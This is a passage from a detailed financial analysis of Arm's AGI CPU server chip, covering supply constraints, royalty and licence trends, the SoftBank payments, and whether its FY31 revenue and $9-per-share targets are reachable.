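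The results also depend on which chip Arm compares its own with. AMD also sells the 192-core EPYC 9965. According to 陶 (2026), in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*, Arm did compare its chip with the 9965 on one task, creating the isolated workspaces in which agents run code, and reported delays up to 45% shorter. This result is useful for coding agents, which can spend much of their time starting up, but it covers only a small part of their work.

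AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) also models a rack, using the 9965. At 100 kilowatts, the rack delivers 2.37 times the throughput of Nvidia's Vera and about 1.6 times that of Intel's Xeon 6980P. The comparison does not include the AGI CPU. Arm and AMD each found their own product about twice as good as a rival's, in comparisons where they chose the workloads, the rack and the competing chip.

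An Arm manager told reporters that the company was offering a starting point for testing, not an industry standard. Reviewers have only just begun to develop alternatives, and Tom's Hardware published its first attempt at a CPU test for agent work in October, in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026). No independent hardware test of the AGI CPU appears to exist yet. The most useful one would measure the power complete servers draw under load, because Arm's claim depends more on that than on the chip's speed. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the AGI CPU is competitive and uses less power than the EPYC 9755, but the factor of two is still Arm's estimate.

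### Arm as a competitor to its own customers

*Hot Chips 2026* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the AGI CPU as coming at the expense of Arm's licensees. The conflict is sharpest for Nvidia and Qualcomm, which want to sell Arm-based CPUs to the same buyers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not sell their processors separately, but they rent them out in their clouds. In its product brief, Arm recommends the AGI CPU to companies that run software on Arm in a public cloud and want the same in their own data centres. If those companies follow the advice, the three cloud providers could lose some business.

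Arm argues that the chip adds to its IP income instead of replacing it. Arm is aiming the chip partly at companies that cannot design a processor and would otherwise buy x86. Awad also promised that Arm would keep developing its CSS products alongside the chip, with compatible software. If more companies run Arm servers, software makers have more reason to support the architecture, which also helps the licensees.

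This is plausible for a customer such as SAP, but less so for Meta, which was discussing a CSS licence before it asked for a finished chip. In Meta's case, the AGI CPU replaced a royalty that Arm might otherwise have earned. Arm still gains, because on Child's figures its own chip earns about five times the gross profit of a CSS-based chip at the same price. For each chip it sells, Arm could lose sales of up to five CSS-based chips by licensees before its gross profit fell, or about four at the lower margin it expects on the first generation. Accounting for development costs would lower both numbers.

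So Arm can afford to lose some royalties, but if a large licensee left altogether, Arm would also lose the royalties on its phone, car or PC chips. So far, hyperscalers are continuing with their own CPUs. Amazon has announced plans to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for agents, and Microsoft has expanded Cobalt 200. The Next Web suggests that hyperscalers could stop designing their own CPUs if Arm's is good enough.

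Most licensees have been polite in public. Arm's press release includes supportive quotes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Marvell. Amazon's is about the success of Graviton and Nvidia's is about its long partnership with Arm, and neither mentions the AGI CPU. Google and Microsoft welcome the chip but also promote their own processors. Marvell, which helps other companies build custom chips, says it will bring Arm technology to new customers.

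Qualcomm is missing from the list of more than 50 supporters. Its absence may have little to do with the AGI CPU, since Arm sued Qualcomm over its licences in 2022 and the two companies have been on poor terms for years.

The licensees' contracts are better evidence than their quotes. Arm signed four new CSS licences for data centres and smartphones in the quarter to September 2026, according to 金融界, so at least some customers were still willing to commit to its designs six months after it became a chip supplier. It is too early to rule out damage, because a company that decided to leave would need years to design a replacement and would keep paying royalties until then.

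### Earlier Arm server chips

Several companies had little success selling Arm-based server processors on the open market before Arm tried it. Qualcomm launched its Centriq chip in 2017 and cut most of the team behind it the following year. Marvell acquired the ThunderX line when it bought the chip's developer, Cavium, in 2018. Two years later it gave up on selling the next version as a standard product and turned to custom chips for large customers.

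Ampere lasted longer, with Oracle as an investor and customer. TechRadar reports that its AmpereOne M has up to 192 custom cores, more than the AGI CPU. Oracle took about a year to offer that chip in its cloud after volume shipments began in late 2024, according to The Next Platform's *“Polaris” AmpereOne M Arm CPUs Sighted In Oracle A4 Instances*. In 2025 SoftBank, which also controls Arm, bought Ampere for $6.5 billion, less than half the revenue Arm expects from the AGI CPU in a single year. Oracle's Larry Ellison said the company had sold its stake because it no longer considered designing its own chips strategic. Oracle still offers Ampere's processors, so the AGI CPU will have to compete there with a chip from another SoftBank company.

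These failures show the risk of relying on good specifications and one or two friendly customers. Conditions are better now. CPUs are scarce, which makes buyers more willing to try a new supplier, and Arm has a much larger business to pay for several generations of chips. Software is also less of an obstacle. When Centriq appeared, few companies ran their main systems on Arm servers, and switching meant testing and often rewriting programs. Amazon's Graviton has since given software makers a reason to do that work. SAP, for example, already runs its HANA database on Graviton, so it has less to change before it can use the AGI CPU.

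## From first orders to $15 billion a year

By early December 2026 Arm had purchase orders for the AGI CPU but had not begun commercial deliveries. It hopes to earn up to $2 billion from the chip in FY27 and FY28 combined. To reach $15 billion in FY31, sales would have to roughly double every year for three years. Broadcom's AI chip business has grown faster than that. AMD, whose position was closer to Arm's, grew much more slowly when it returned to the server market.

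### The first $2 billion

Some of Arm's figures for FY27 and FY28 describe customer demand, some describe the manufacturing capacity Arm has secured, and others describe the revenue it expects.

| 2026 | Customer demand | Supply | Expected revenue | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than $1bn | "Locked up" for the start of production | About $1bn, mostly in FY28 | Samples |
| May | More than $2bn | Enough for $1bn | Still $1bn | – |
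| July | Further above $2bn | Secured for $1bn, seeking more | $1bn, with more confidence of exceeding it | Initial product at several customers |
| November | Still growing | Expanding, no figure given | Up to $2bn, with more confidence than in July | First commercial deliveries due January to March 2027 |

In March, Child told investors that Arm had "line of sight" to more than $1 billion of demand over two years. When an analyst asked about revenue later that day, Child used the same $1 billion as his starting point for FY28. Supply did not seem to be a problem for Arm itself. Eric Hayes, its head of operations, said at Arm's investor session that its supply was "locked up very well" and that its volumes were small enough for suppliers to handle easily.

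By May, demand had passed $2 billion, but Arm left its revenue outlook at $1 billion because wafers, memory and packaging were scarce, according to StatementDog's *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Wccftech wrongly reported in a headline that Arm had doubled its revenue forecast, when only the demand figure had doubled.

On Arm's July earnings call, Haas said the company had secured the capacity for the first $1 billion. He also said Arm had committed to that supply in May, so the July statement may have added little. Child mentioned "optimizing our customer mix and commercial terms", which suggests that Arm was choosing which orders to fill first. In September, Haas told CNBC that supply, not demand, was holding back revenue from the chip (Holloway, 2026, *Arm CEO*).

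According to 凤凰网, Arm was adding capacity in November and was more confident of earning up to $2 billion than it had been 90 days earlier. 金融界's *Arm第二财季营收14.4亿美元，同比增27%创第二财季营收纪录* (2026) also gives $2 billion as the most Arm expects. Arm has not said how much capacity it now has beyond the first $1 billion. Revenue of $1.5 billion over the two years would be consistent with everything the company has said.

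The demand figures may also be too high. In a shortage, buyers often place orders with several suppliers and cancel some later. Purchase orders are firmer than expressions of interest, but Arm has not published their value or cancellation terms. The orders reach into calendar 2027, while FY28 runs until March 2028, so they may cover only part of the period.

It is unclear whether the first deliveries are late. In March, Awad expected production by the end of 2026. In July, Child said that shipping would start "at the end of this year", which Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, took to mean the calendar year. In August, *Arm details AGI server CPU with two 70-core N3P chiplets* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the chip worked as planned and that Arm was on track to ship it within months. Deliveries in January to March 2027 could therefore be up to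 three months late. But Child may have meant Arm's fiscal year, which ends in March. On the same call, Arm discussed its expected margins on the chip for "Q4 of this year", which is January to March in fiscal terms. A delay of one quarter would make little difference to FY31 revenue.

Arm plans to update its forecasts for chip revenue and margins when it reports its October to December results in early 2027. It will report chip sales separately once they reach 10% of revenue, which Child expects in FY28. If the IP business grows by 15% a year to about $6.5 billion in FY28, chips would have to bring in a little over $700 million to reach 10% of the total.

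### Why Arm can't just buy more supply

On the July call, Arya also asked why Arm could not secure supply for just $1 billion more. He put the market at $50 billion and pointed out that several manufacturers can make such chips. Haas replied that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million of extra supply, and that CPU makers with their own factories could not meet demand either. He listed wafers, substrates, test capacity and memory as scarce.

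TSMC makes the chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Arm could not quickly switch to another manufacturer, because it would first have to rework the design for that company's process. The chip's layout may at least help Arm get more usable silicon from each wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip has two pieces of silicon with 70 cores each. Even the largest version leaves four of the 140 cores unused, and the smaller versions leave more, so Arm can probably still sell many pieces that have a few faulty cores.

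The silicon then goes onto a substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the server. The AGI CPU uses an ordinary package, so Arm doesn't have to wait for the advanced packaging that the largest AI accelerators need, but ordinary substrates are scarce too. Each finished chip also has to go through a test machine before Arm can ship it, and those machines are also in short supply.

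Memory is a separate problem because Arm's customers buy it themselves. In March, Child said memory shortages were a bigger challenge for Arm than finding customers. The AGI CPU has twelve memory channels, so a server needs at least twelve memory modules per processor to use its full bandwidth. At roughly $2,000 a chip, $2 billion of sales would mean a million chips and at least 12 million modules. Customers who can't get the modules have little reason to take delivery of the processors, so Arm could miss its revenue figure even if it secures all the supplies it is responsible for.

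Supply seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. At the gross margin of about 40% that Arm expects on the first generation, another $1 billion of sales would cost around $600 million to produce. Arm had $3.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网. But suppliers with full factories have to decide whose orders come first, and Arm is a new buyer of finished chips. Hayes argued in March that suppliers saw Arm as a new sales channel that needed only a small investment. That may well help Arm get its first few hundred thousand chips, but it will help less when Arm needs several times as many.

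Arm also needs all the parts in matching quantities. Timm Schulze-Melander, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, asked in July whether one missing component could hold up everything else. Haas said there was no such single point of failure. This is a little hard to reconcile with his own list, since a shortage of any one item on it would limit shipments. He may have meant only that Arm had secured the parts for the orders it had already promised to fill.

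Child expects supply to stay tight through FY28 and to expand considerably in calendar 2028 and 2029, roughly FY29 and FY30. He cited estimates that wafer capacity would grow by 70% to 100%, and memory capacity by even more. Even if the industry's wafer capacity doubled, Arm's share of it would have to almost quadruple for its chip revenue to grow from $2 billion to $15 billion at the same revenue per wafer. Higher prices, or processes that fit more cores on a wafer, would reduce the share it needs. Arm would also be starting from a very small share, but its competitors plan to grow too, and many of them use TSMC's factories.

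Another analyst, Gary Mobley of StoneX, asked about demand in FY29 to FY31 and whether the $15 billion already allowed for supply problems. Haas gave no demand figure for those years. He said Arm had based the target on its view of supply in March, and that supply had clearly become an issue since then.

### The growth needed after FY28

If chip revenue is $2 billion in FY28, it has to grow 7.5-fold in three years to reach $15 billion, or about 96% a year. Starting from $1 billion, it would have to grow 15-fold, or 147% a year.

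The 96% growth rate is slightly too low because Arm's $2 billion covers two fiscal years, FY27 and FY28. Deliveries will start in January 2027 at the earliest, so FY27 can contribute only a small part of it. If FY27 contributed $0.1 billion, FY28 would bring in $1.9 billion and the required growth would be 99% a year.

In March, Child expected revenue of about $1 billion in FY28, doubling in each of the next two years and then slightly more than doubling in FY31. That would mean $2 billion in FY29, $4 billion in FY30 and a little over $8 billion in FY31, not much more than half of the target. He was answering a question live and may have been speaking loosely, or he may already have had a higher figure for FY28 in mind. With the same growth rates, starting from $2 billion would give $4 billion, $8 billion and about $16 billion. The improvement since March is good news for Arm, but at Child's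 growth rates Arm needed it just to reach the original target.

This makes it harder to share Haas's optimism from June, when he said the $15 billion could come early. To go from $2 billion in FY28 to $15 billion in FY30, Arm would have to increase its chip revenue by 174% a year. Child was more careful in July, saying that Arm had higher internal targets but was mostly focused on the $2 billion until more supply came online. If supply loosens only during 2028 and 2029, as he expects, Arm is unlikely to reach $15 billion a year early.

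The table illustrates one possible path, and Arm has published nothing this detailed. The table assumes that the average price rises steadily from $2,000 in FY28 to $5,000 in FY31.

| | Chip revenue | Growth | Average price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY27 | $0.1bn | – | $2,000 | 50,000 |
| FY28 | $1.9bn | – | $2,000 | 950,000 |
| FY29 | $3.8bn | 100% | $2,700 | 1.4 million |
| FY30 | $7.6bn | 100% | $3,700 | 2.1 million |
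| FY31 | $15.0bn | 97% | $5,000 | 3.0 million |

On this path, the number of chips only triples after FY28, while revenue grows almost eightfold. If chips become more expensive because they have more cores, and the price per core stays the same, Arm has to sell nearly eight times as many cores, so three times the wafers might not be enough.

Almost half of the FY31 revenue comes from growth planned for the final year. If the whole plan ran a year late, Arm would report $7.6 billion in FY31, even if nothing else went wrong.

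Arm has given some support for the price increase. At the investor session, Drew Henry, who runs Arm's automotive and robotics business, said that most people assume next-generation prices will go up "by $50, maybe $75, maybe even double". He almost certainly meant 50% and 75%, since $50 is only 2.5% of the price of a $2,000 chip. Two increases of 50% would bring the price to $4,500 in the third generation, and two of 75% to about $6,100. An average of $5,000 in FY31 is therefore reasonable if most chips sold by then are third-generation. If buyers are still taking many second-generation chips, the average would be lower.

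### How fast other chip businesses grew

AMD is probably the best comparison, because it also had to win over data centre customers with a new line of CPUs made by TSMC. It had almost disappeared from the server market when it launched its EPYC processors in 2017. At first it combined server sales with sales of chips for games consoles, so there is no separate figure for servers in the early years. AMD later reported data centre revenue of $1.7 billion for 2020, $3.7 billion for 2021, $6.0 billion for 2022 and $6.5 billion for 2023. These figures include some accelerators and networking products, so its CPU revenue was lower.

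AMD had some advantages that Arm lacks. EPYC processors ran existing x86 software, and Intel, the only large competitor, had repeated manufacturing delays. Even so, big customers took several generations of the chip to move their orders. Growth then nearly stopped in 2023, when cloud companies cut back their orders. AMD's data centre revenue did not pass $15 billion until 2025, eight years after the EPYC launch, and that total included billions of dollars from accelerators. Arm wants to reach the same level with CPUs alone, about four years after its first deliveries.

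Arm is entering a more favourable market than AMD did. AMD had to take most of its sales from Intel, whereas Arm can sell into a shortage and a fast-growing market. AMD's CPU revenue has recently grown about as fast as its data centre business did between 2020 and 2023, even though AMD is now a much larger supplier. AMD's early record suggests customers may be slow to switch, but Arm could plausibly grow a good deal faster than AMD did.

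Broadcom's AI revenue has grown faster than Arm's would need to grow to get from $2 billion to $15 billion a year. Broadcom helps Google and a few other large companies turn their own AI accelerator designs into finished chips. It reported AI revenue, including networking chips, of $3.8 billion in fiscal 2023, $12.2 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. Growth slowed from more than 200% in 2024 to about 65% in 2025. Broadcom had already worked with Google on several generations of its TPU when AI spending took off. It had only a few customers, all very large, so one buyer's decision to expand could add billions of dollars in revenue within a year.

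| Business | Period | Revenue | Multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, data centre | 2020 to 2023 | $1.7bn to $6.5bn | 3.9 | 57% |
| Broadcom, AI chips | 2023 to 2025 | $3.8bn to $20bn | 5.3 | 129% |
| Arm, AGI CPU, starting from $2bn | FY28 to FY31 | $2bn to $15bn | 7.5 | 96% |
| Arm, AGI CPU, starting from $1bn | FY28 to FY31 | $1bn to $15bn | 15 | 147% |

Arm resembles Broadcom in that its largest partner, Meta, could increase its orders very quickly. But a company that has designed an accelerator with Broadcom has no ready-made replacement for that chip, while an AGI CPU customer can turn to AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Broadcom also sustained that average growth rate for only two years, and Arm needs to sustain it for three.

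Nvidia is harder to use as a comparison because it has counted CPU sales as part of its much larger data centre revenue, leaving no series of annual figures to compare with AMD's. Haas told investors in March that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said a week earlier that the Vera processor would be a multi-billion-dollar business. Haas added that six months before, Huang had essentially not thought of Nvidia as having a CPU business. If Vera does grow that quickly, it will be in large part because Nvidia can sell it with accelerators its customers already want. Nvidia also buys far more from TSMC than Arm does, which should help it get capacity. Arm has neither advantage, so fast growth at Nvidia would be better evidence of the size of the market than of Arm's prospects.

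### The chips that come next

Arm cannot earn $15 billion a year in FY31 from the current AGI CPU alone, because the chip will be more than four years old when that fiscal year starts and competitors are already moving to newer manufacturing processes. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026), published the day after the launch, similarly said that a lot depends on Arm's plans for follow-on chips.

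Arm has disclosed very little about its later chips. Its roadmap slide in March showed one chip for 2026 and another for 2027. When a Reuters journalist asked at Arm's press session how the company would make and package the later chips, Awad declined to talk about the next one. In July an analyst asked when Arm would offer 192 or 256 cores. Haas gave no date or core count but said the industry was clearly moving towards more cores.

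At the launch, Awad said Arm was looking at Nvidia's NVLink for connecting later versions to accelerators. He called this "a natural extension" because the AGI CPU is based on a CSS, and Arm had already announced that a future CSS would support NVLink. The current chip uses PCIe, the standard connection inside servers.

In September, Awad introduced a new CSS, Neoverse CSS N4, in *Arm expands AI infrastructure for the agentic era*. It is a different product from the second AGI CPU. Child said in March that Arm's engineering work for SoftBank concerns possible demand for accelerators in Stargate, a large data centre project, and is also unrelated to the AGI CPU.

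Arm has said more about customers for its later chips than about the chips themselves. Awad told investors that Arm had committed customers for the first two generations, including Meta and others he did not name, and was defining the third with customers. He did not say how many chips they had committed to buy. A company can help define a processor and still order very few, so his statements are better evidence that Arm will build the chips than that it will sell $15 billion worth a year.

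The dates leave limited room for delay. The first generation will have taken about ten to twelve months to go from samples to commercial deliveries. Customers should receive samples of the second in 2027, so at the same pace Arm would start selling it in volume in 2028, probably in FY29. Arm has given no date for the third, but if it follows a year later, it would arrive in time to provide a large part of FY31 revenue.

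New server processors are often late. Intel planned to launch its Sapphire Rapids chip in 2021 but launched it in January 2023, and the delay helped AMD win customers. If Arm's third generation were a year or more late, Arm would have to rely mainly on the second in FY31. At Henry's price increases of 50% to 75%, a second-generation chip would cost about $3,000 to $3,500. Selling the 3 million chips in the illustration at those prices would bring in $9 billion to $10.5 billion. To reach $15 billion, Arm would have to sell between 4.3 million and 5 million.

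## The $10 billion expected from licences and royalties

Arm's $25 billion target for FY31 includes $10 billion from its IP business, which has to grow by about 15% a year to reach that amount. The business has grown faster than that so far in FY27, but mostly because of licences. Growth in royalties, which matter more to the plan, slowed sharply in the summer of 2026.

### How Arm gets to $10 billion

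Child expects royalties to grow by an average of 20% a year, from $2.61 billion in FY26 to $6.5 billion in FY31. Licences would then have to grow by almost 9% a year to bring in the other $3.5 billion. Child did not give a licence figure for FY31, but on Arm's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in February he put long-term licence growth at mid to high single digits, which would give nearly the same total.

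| | FY26 | FY31 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | $2.61bn | $6.5bn | 20% |
| Licences | $2.31bn | $3.5bn | 9% |
| IP business | $4.92bn | $10.0bn | 15% |

Royalties grew by only about 14% a year over the five years before the forecast, though by more than 20% in the last two. Child warned that they might grow by less than 20% in some years, because markets dip and customers sometimes use up stocks of unsold chips. If growth went back to 14%, royalties would reach $5.0 billion in FY31, and licences would have to grow by about 17% a year to make up the rest of the $10 billion.

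### Higher rates and more cores

Arm can collect more royalties from the same chip sales if customers move to newer designs. Child said the royalty rate roughly doubled between Armv8 and Armv9, the two latest versions of Arm's architecture, and doubled again for a CSS. Phone makers also get a new CSS every year, generally at a higher royalty rate than the previous year's.

A customer can move to Armv9 or CSS only once, though. On the July call, Haas said the vast majority of smartphone customers had already moved to Armv9, so most of the remaining gain from these moves has to come from CSS. In February, Child said CSS accounted for a percentage of royalties in the teens and could reach 50% over the next couple of years. If the share rose from 15% to 50%, and CSS earned twice the royalty rate of everything else, royalties would rise by about 23% on the same chip sales, little more than one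 year's growth under Arm's plan. Even if every customer switched to CSS, royalties would rise by about 85%, while Arm's plan requires about 150%. The rest has to come from annual rate increases and from customers selling more chips, or more expensive ones.

Child also counts on the 20% yearly rise in cores per data centre chip. This helps Arm only if the extra cores raise the chip's price, which they probably will. But Child gave this figure for data centre chips alone, and phones still bring in more royalties than data centres do.

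### What the contracts cover

Signed contracts set the rates for about 70% of the royalties Arm forecasts for FY27 to FY31, and for about 60% of those in FY31. On the plan's figures, that 60% is worth $3.9 billion, more than all of Arm's royalties in FY26. Child said almost all of the remaining 40% would come from existing customers, typically at higher rates.

The cover varies with how quickly each industry changes its designs. It is 95% for cars and robots, 85% for data centres and networking, and 65% for phones and other consumer devices.

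These contracts fix the royalty rate, but not how many chips a customer will ship or the price of each chip. The $3.9 billion is therefore an agreed rate multiplied by Arm's own estimate of future sales. If a phone chip company sells a fifth fewer chips at the same price, Arm collects a fifth less from it. The contracts mainly protect Arm against customers bargaining for lower rates, which is useful now that Arm competes with some of them.

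A court ruling could also reduce Arm's royalty income. In October 2026 a jury found that Arm had breached its agreement with Qualcomm and interfered with Qualcomm's business, but awarded only $2 in damages (Moon, 2026, *Qualcomm wins lawsuit against Arm but will only receive two bucks*). Arm called the verdict "favorable", but the judge could still suspend royalty fees for five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. A suspension that began in 2027 would last beyond the end of FY31. Child's forecast gives no figures for individual customers, so outsiders can't work out the cost, but Qualcomm is one of the largest suppliers of phone chips.

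### Phones and data centres in 2026

Royalties grew by 22% in April to June 2026, slightly faster than the plan requires, and by 8% in the next quarter. The table compares both quarters with July to September 2025, using figures from Arm (2025), its earnings calls and 凤凰网. Annualised contract value (ACV) is the yearly value of signed licence contracts, which evens out the timing of large deals.

| | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
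|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | $620m (+21%) | $715m (+22%) | $670m (+8%) |
| Licences | $515m | $574m (+23%) | $773m (+50%) |
| Of which SoftBank | $178m | $193m | about $200m expected |
| Growth in ACV | 28% | 13% | 12% |

Analysts had expected royalties of about $721 million for July to September, according to *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026). That would have been 16% growth, although Arm had told them in July to expect growth in the low teens. Some of the miss was therefore due to analysts' excessive optimism, but royalties also fell short of Arm's guidance, which implied about $700 million.

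Arm blames weak phone sales on expensive memory, which raises phone prices. In February, Child played down this risk. He expected phone makers to protect their premium models, which earn Arm its highest royalties, and to cut back on cheap phones with older designs. He estimated that a 20% fall in phone shipments would cost Arm only 1% or 2% of its total royalties. By July, he said the weakness had spread to mid-range and more expensive phones, and he lowered his forecast for FY27 royalty growth from about 20% to the high teens.

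The February estimate of 1% or 2% now looks much too low. Royalties in July to September were 10% below the $744 million that 20% growth would have produced. Arm had never promised 20% growth for every quarter, and phones may not explain the whole gap.

Data centre royalties doubled over the same period, but royalties from the rest of the business appear to have fallen. In February, Child said data centres made up somewhere between the teens and 20% of the business, and smartphones 40% to 45%. If data centres made up 15% of royalties a year earlier, doubling would have added $93 million. Total royalties rose by only $50 million, so everything else must have fallen by about 8%. If the starting share was 10%, the fall would be about 2%. Royalties from cars and robots rose by 50%, so those from phones and other consumer devices must have fallen by more than these averages. In July, Haas had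 still forecast double-digit growth in smartphone royalties despite falling phone sales.

Customers reported shipping more than 10 billion Arm-based chips in the quarter, 1.5 billion more than a year earlier, but Arm's average royalty fell from about 7.3 cents per chip to 6.7 cents. This is likely because customers sold more cheap controllers and fewer phone processors, which cost much more. Higher royalty rates on new designs did not make up for this shift.

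Child expected the phone market to recover and royalty growth to return to about 20% next year and beyond. Royalties rose by about 15% in the first half of FY27, so they would have to grow by 19% to 23% in the second half to reach the high teens for the year. In November it was still unclear when the phone market would recover, and Goldman Sachs named the timing as one of the things investors would watch next, according to 羅.

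One poor year would make the FY31 target only slightly harder to reach. If royalties grew by only 12% in FY27, they would have to grow by 22% a year afterwards instead of 20%. Several weak years in the phone market would be more serious, because data centres would have to provide nearly all of the growth.

Suppose data centres brought in 17% of royalties in FY26, or about $0.45 billion, and all other royalties grow by 7% a year, the rate Child expects for sales of phone and consumer chips. Data centre royalties would then have to grow by 50% a year, to about $3.5 billion in FY31. They are growing at twice that rate now, but from a small base.

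At royalty rates of 5% to 10%, $3.5 billion in royalties would require chip sales of $35 billion to $70 billion a year. Some of those would be networking chips, where Arm's designs are already common. But the total is still large compared with Arm's original estimate of a $100 billion CPU market, especially as Arm wants to sell another $15 billion of chips itself. It would be much easier to reach in the $220 billion market that AMD forecasts. If the data centre market disappoints, Arm will probably miss both its licence and royalty target and its chip sales target.

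### Large deals and SoftBank

In July, Child said that licences would at least make up for any weakness in royalties, and in the next quarter they did. Arm had forecast licence growth of about 30% and reported 50%. The extra revenue was about $100 million, roughly three times the shortfall in royalties. Licences supplied more than 80% of the company's growth that quarter. Hsiao (2026), in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, also points out that the gain came mostly from licensing deals rather than recurring income.

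Arm attributed the jump in licence revenue to strong demand, the timing and size of several large deals, and revenue from contracts it had signed earlier. New licences can lead to royalties later, so the increase is more than a one-off gain. But it doesn't show that licence revenue can keep growing at close to 50%.

ACV is a better guide to the trend. Its growth has slowed from 28% at the end of 2025 to 12%, which is still above the roughly 9% the plan needs. ACV was only $1.79 billion in September, though, compared with about $2.7 billion of licence revenue over the previous twelve months. ACV may leave out some kinds of income, but the gap suggests that recent licence revenue has been unusually high. If licence revenue fell back to the level of ACV and then grew by 12% a year, it would be about $2.8 billion in FY31, $0.7 billion less than the plan needs.

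SoftBank, Arm's controlling shareholder, pays Arm about $200 million a quarter for technology licences and design services. These payments made up 40% of licence revenue in October to December 2025 and 34% in April to June 2026. They do not explain the jump in July to September, because licence revenue excluding SoftBank would still have grown by about 70%, assuming SoftBank paid the expected $200 million.

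Child called this income "durable" in February, saying it relates to current generations of technology and will continue as SoftBank carries out its AI plans. But the payments depend on the plans of SoftBank, which controls Arm, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an unrelated company would have bought the same services at the same price. SoftBank also has other large investments to finance. When an analyst asked in February whether it might have to sell Arm shares to pay for them, Haas said that SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, did not want to sell a single share.

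Child expects SoftBank's licence payments to grow at a high single-digit rate. They would rise from about $800 million in FY27 to roughly $1.1 billion in FY31, close to a third of the licence revenue in the plan.

### If growth is slower than planned

The table shows what Arm would earn from its IP business in FY31 under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Royalties | Licences | IP revenue in FY31 |
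|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's plan | $6.5bn | $3.5bn | $10.0bn |
| SoftBank stops paying, the rest goes to plan | $6.5bn | $2.4bn | $8.9bn |
| Royalties grow 14% a year, licences go to plan | $5.0bn | $3.5bn | $8.5bn |
| Both grow 10% a year | $4.2bn | $3.7bn | $7.9bn |

In the last case, the IP business's growth would have to slow markedly. Arm forecast revenue of about $1.54 billion for October to December 2026, before any commercial deliveries of the AGI CPU. Even if the IP business did not grow in the following quarter, its FY27 revenue would be about $5.8 billion, 17% more than in FY26. For revenue to end up at $7.9 billion, growth would then have to fall to about 8% a year.

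If licences and royalties brought in $7.9 billion instead of $10 billion, and the AGI CPU still brought in $15 billion, Arm's total revenue would be $22.9 billion, 8% below the target. A one-year delay to the chip's growth would cost more revenue, about $7.4 billion on the path illustrated earlier. But nearly all IP revenue is gross profit, so losing $2.1 billion of it would hurt profit about as much as losing $4.2 billion of chip sales at a 50% margin.

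## How $25 billion of revenue becomes $9 a share

Arm's target of more than $9 a share in FY31 follows from its revenue targets if the chip business keeps about 35% of its revenue as operating profit and Arm pays tax at about 15%. The target depends heavily on the gross margin of the AGI CPU, which Arm expects to start at around 40% and needs to raise to 50%. The $9 excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, which currently equals about two-thirds of Arm's non-GAAP operating profit.

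### What Arm keeps from a $1,000 chip

In Child's example of a $1,000 chip, Arm makes a gross profit of about $50 from a CPU design, $100 from a CSS and $500 from a finished chip. Arm has to pay its engineers and sales staff out of that money. After those costs, Child expects it to keep over 65% of IP revenue and over 30% of chip revenue in FY31. That would leave roughly $33 from the CPU design, $65 from the CSS and $300 from the finished chip, so selling the chip would still bring in about five to nine times as much profit.

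Arm's gross margin will fall even if its plan succeeds, because it has to pay to manufacture its own chips. Its non-GAAP gross margin was 97.9% in July to September 2026, according to 凤凰网, and would be about 70% in FY31. The operating margin was 44% in the same quarter and would hold steady or rise slightly, because Arm expects revenue to grow much faster than its spending on staff and research. That spending would fall from 54% of revenue now to about a quarter in FY31.

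### Rebuilding the FY31 profit

The table applies the lowest margins Child gave to his revenue targets. Operating costs are the difference between gross and operating profit.

| FY31 | IP business | AGI CPU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $15.0bn | $25.0bn |
| Gross profit | $9.9bn (99%) | $7.5bn (50%) | $17.4bn (70%) |
| Operating costs | $3.4bn | $3.0bn | $6.4bn |
| Operating profit | $6.5bn (65%) | $4.5bn (30%) | $11.0bn (44%) |

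Child did not give a tax rate or a number of shares. Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026) for April to June lists 1.08 billion shares, including some that staff have yet to receive. The British tax rate is 25%, but Arm has recently paid less on its non-GAAP profit. In July to September, its operating profit was $638 million and its net profit was $566 million. If it also earned about $31 million in interest, as it did the quarter before, its tax rate was about 15%.

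At that rate, an operating profit of $11.0 billion gives $8.66 a share. To reach the $9 target, Arm would need a tax rate below 12% or a higher profit. But Child's margins were minimums, and according to StatementDog, Arm told investors in May to expect an operating margin of about 35% on chips. That margin would raise operating profit to $11.75 billion and earnings to $9.25 a share.

The AGI CPU would then supply 60% of Arm's revenue but only 45% of its operating profit. The IP business alone would earn about $5.10 a share, nearly three times what the whole company earned in FY26. To do that, it would need both $10 billion of revenue and a 65% margin, 5 percentage points above Arm's previous long-term target.

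### Do the operating costs fit?

Child expects operating costs to grow by a mid-teens percentage each year. Based on Arm's quarterly figures, they were about $2.7 billion in FY26 on a non-GAAP basis. At 15% annual growth, they would reach $5.4 billion in FY31, leaving an operating profit of $12.0 billion, or about $9.40 a share.

Costs would have to grow 19% a year to reach the $6.4 billion in the table. With a 35% margin on chips, they would be $5.65 billion, which means growth of 16% a year. Child's cost forecast therefore fits the margin Arm gave in May better than the minimum he gave in March, and it supports "more than $9" a share.

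Child also said that revenue would grow more than 2.5 times faster than "total costs". This is only true if he meant operating costs, which would double while revenue rises fivefold. Including manufacturing, Arm's costs would rise about 4.6-fold, nearly as fast as revenue.

So far, Arm's costs are growing slightly too fast. They rose by 18% in April to June 2026 and 19% in the following quarter, and Arm forecast about $825 million for October to December. At that pace, they would reach about $3.2 billion in FY27, 18% more than in FY26. Growth would then have to slow to about 14% a year for costs to end up at $5.4 billion.

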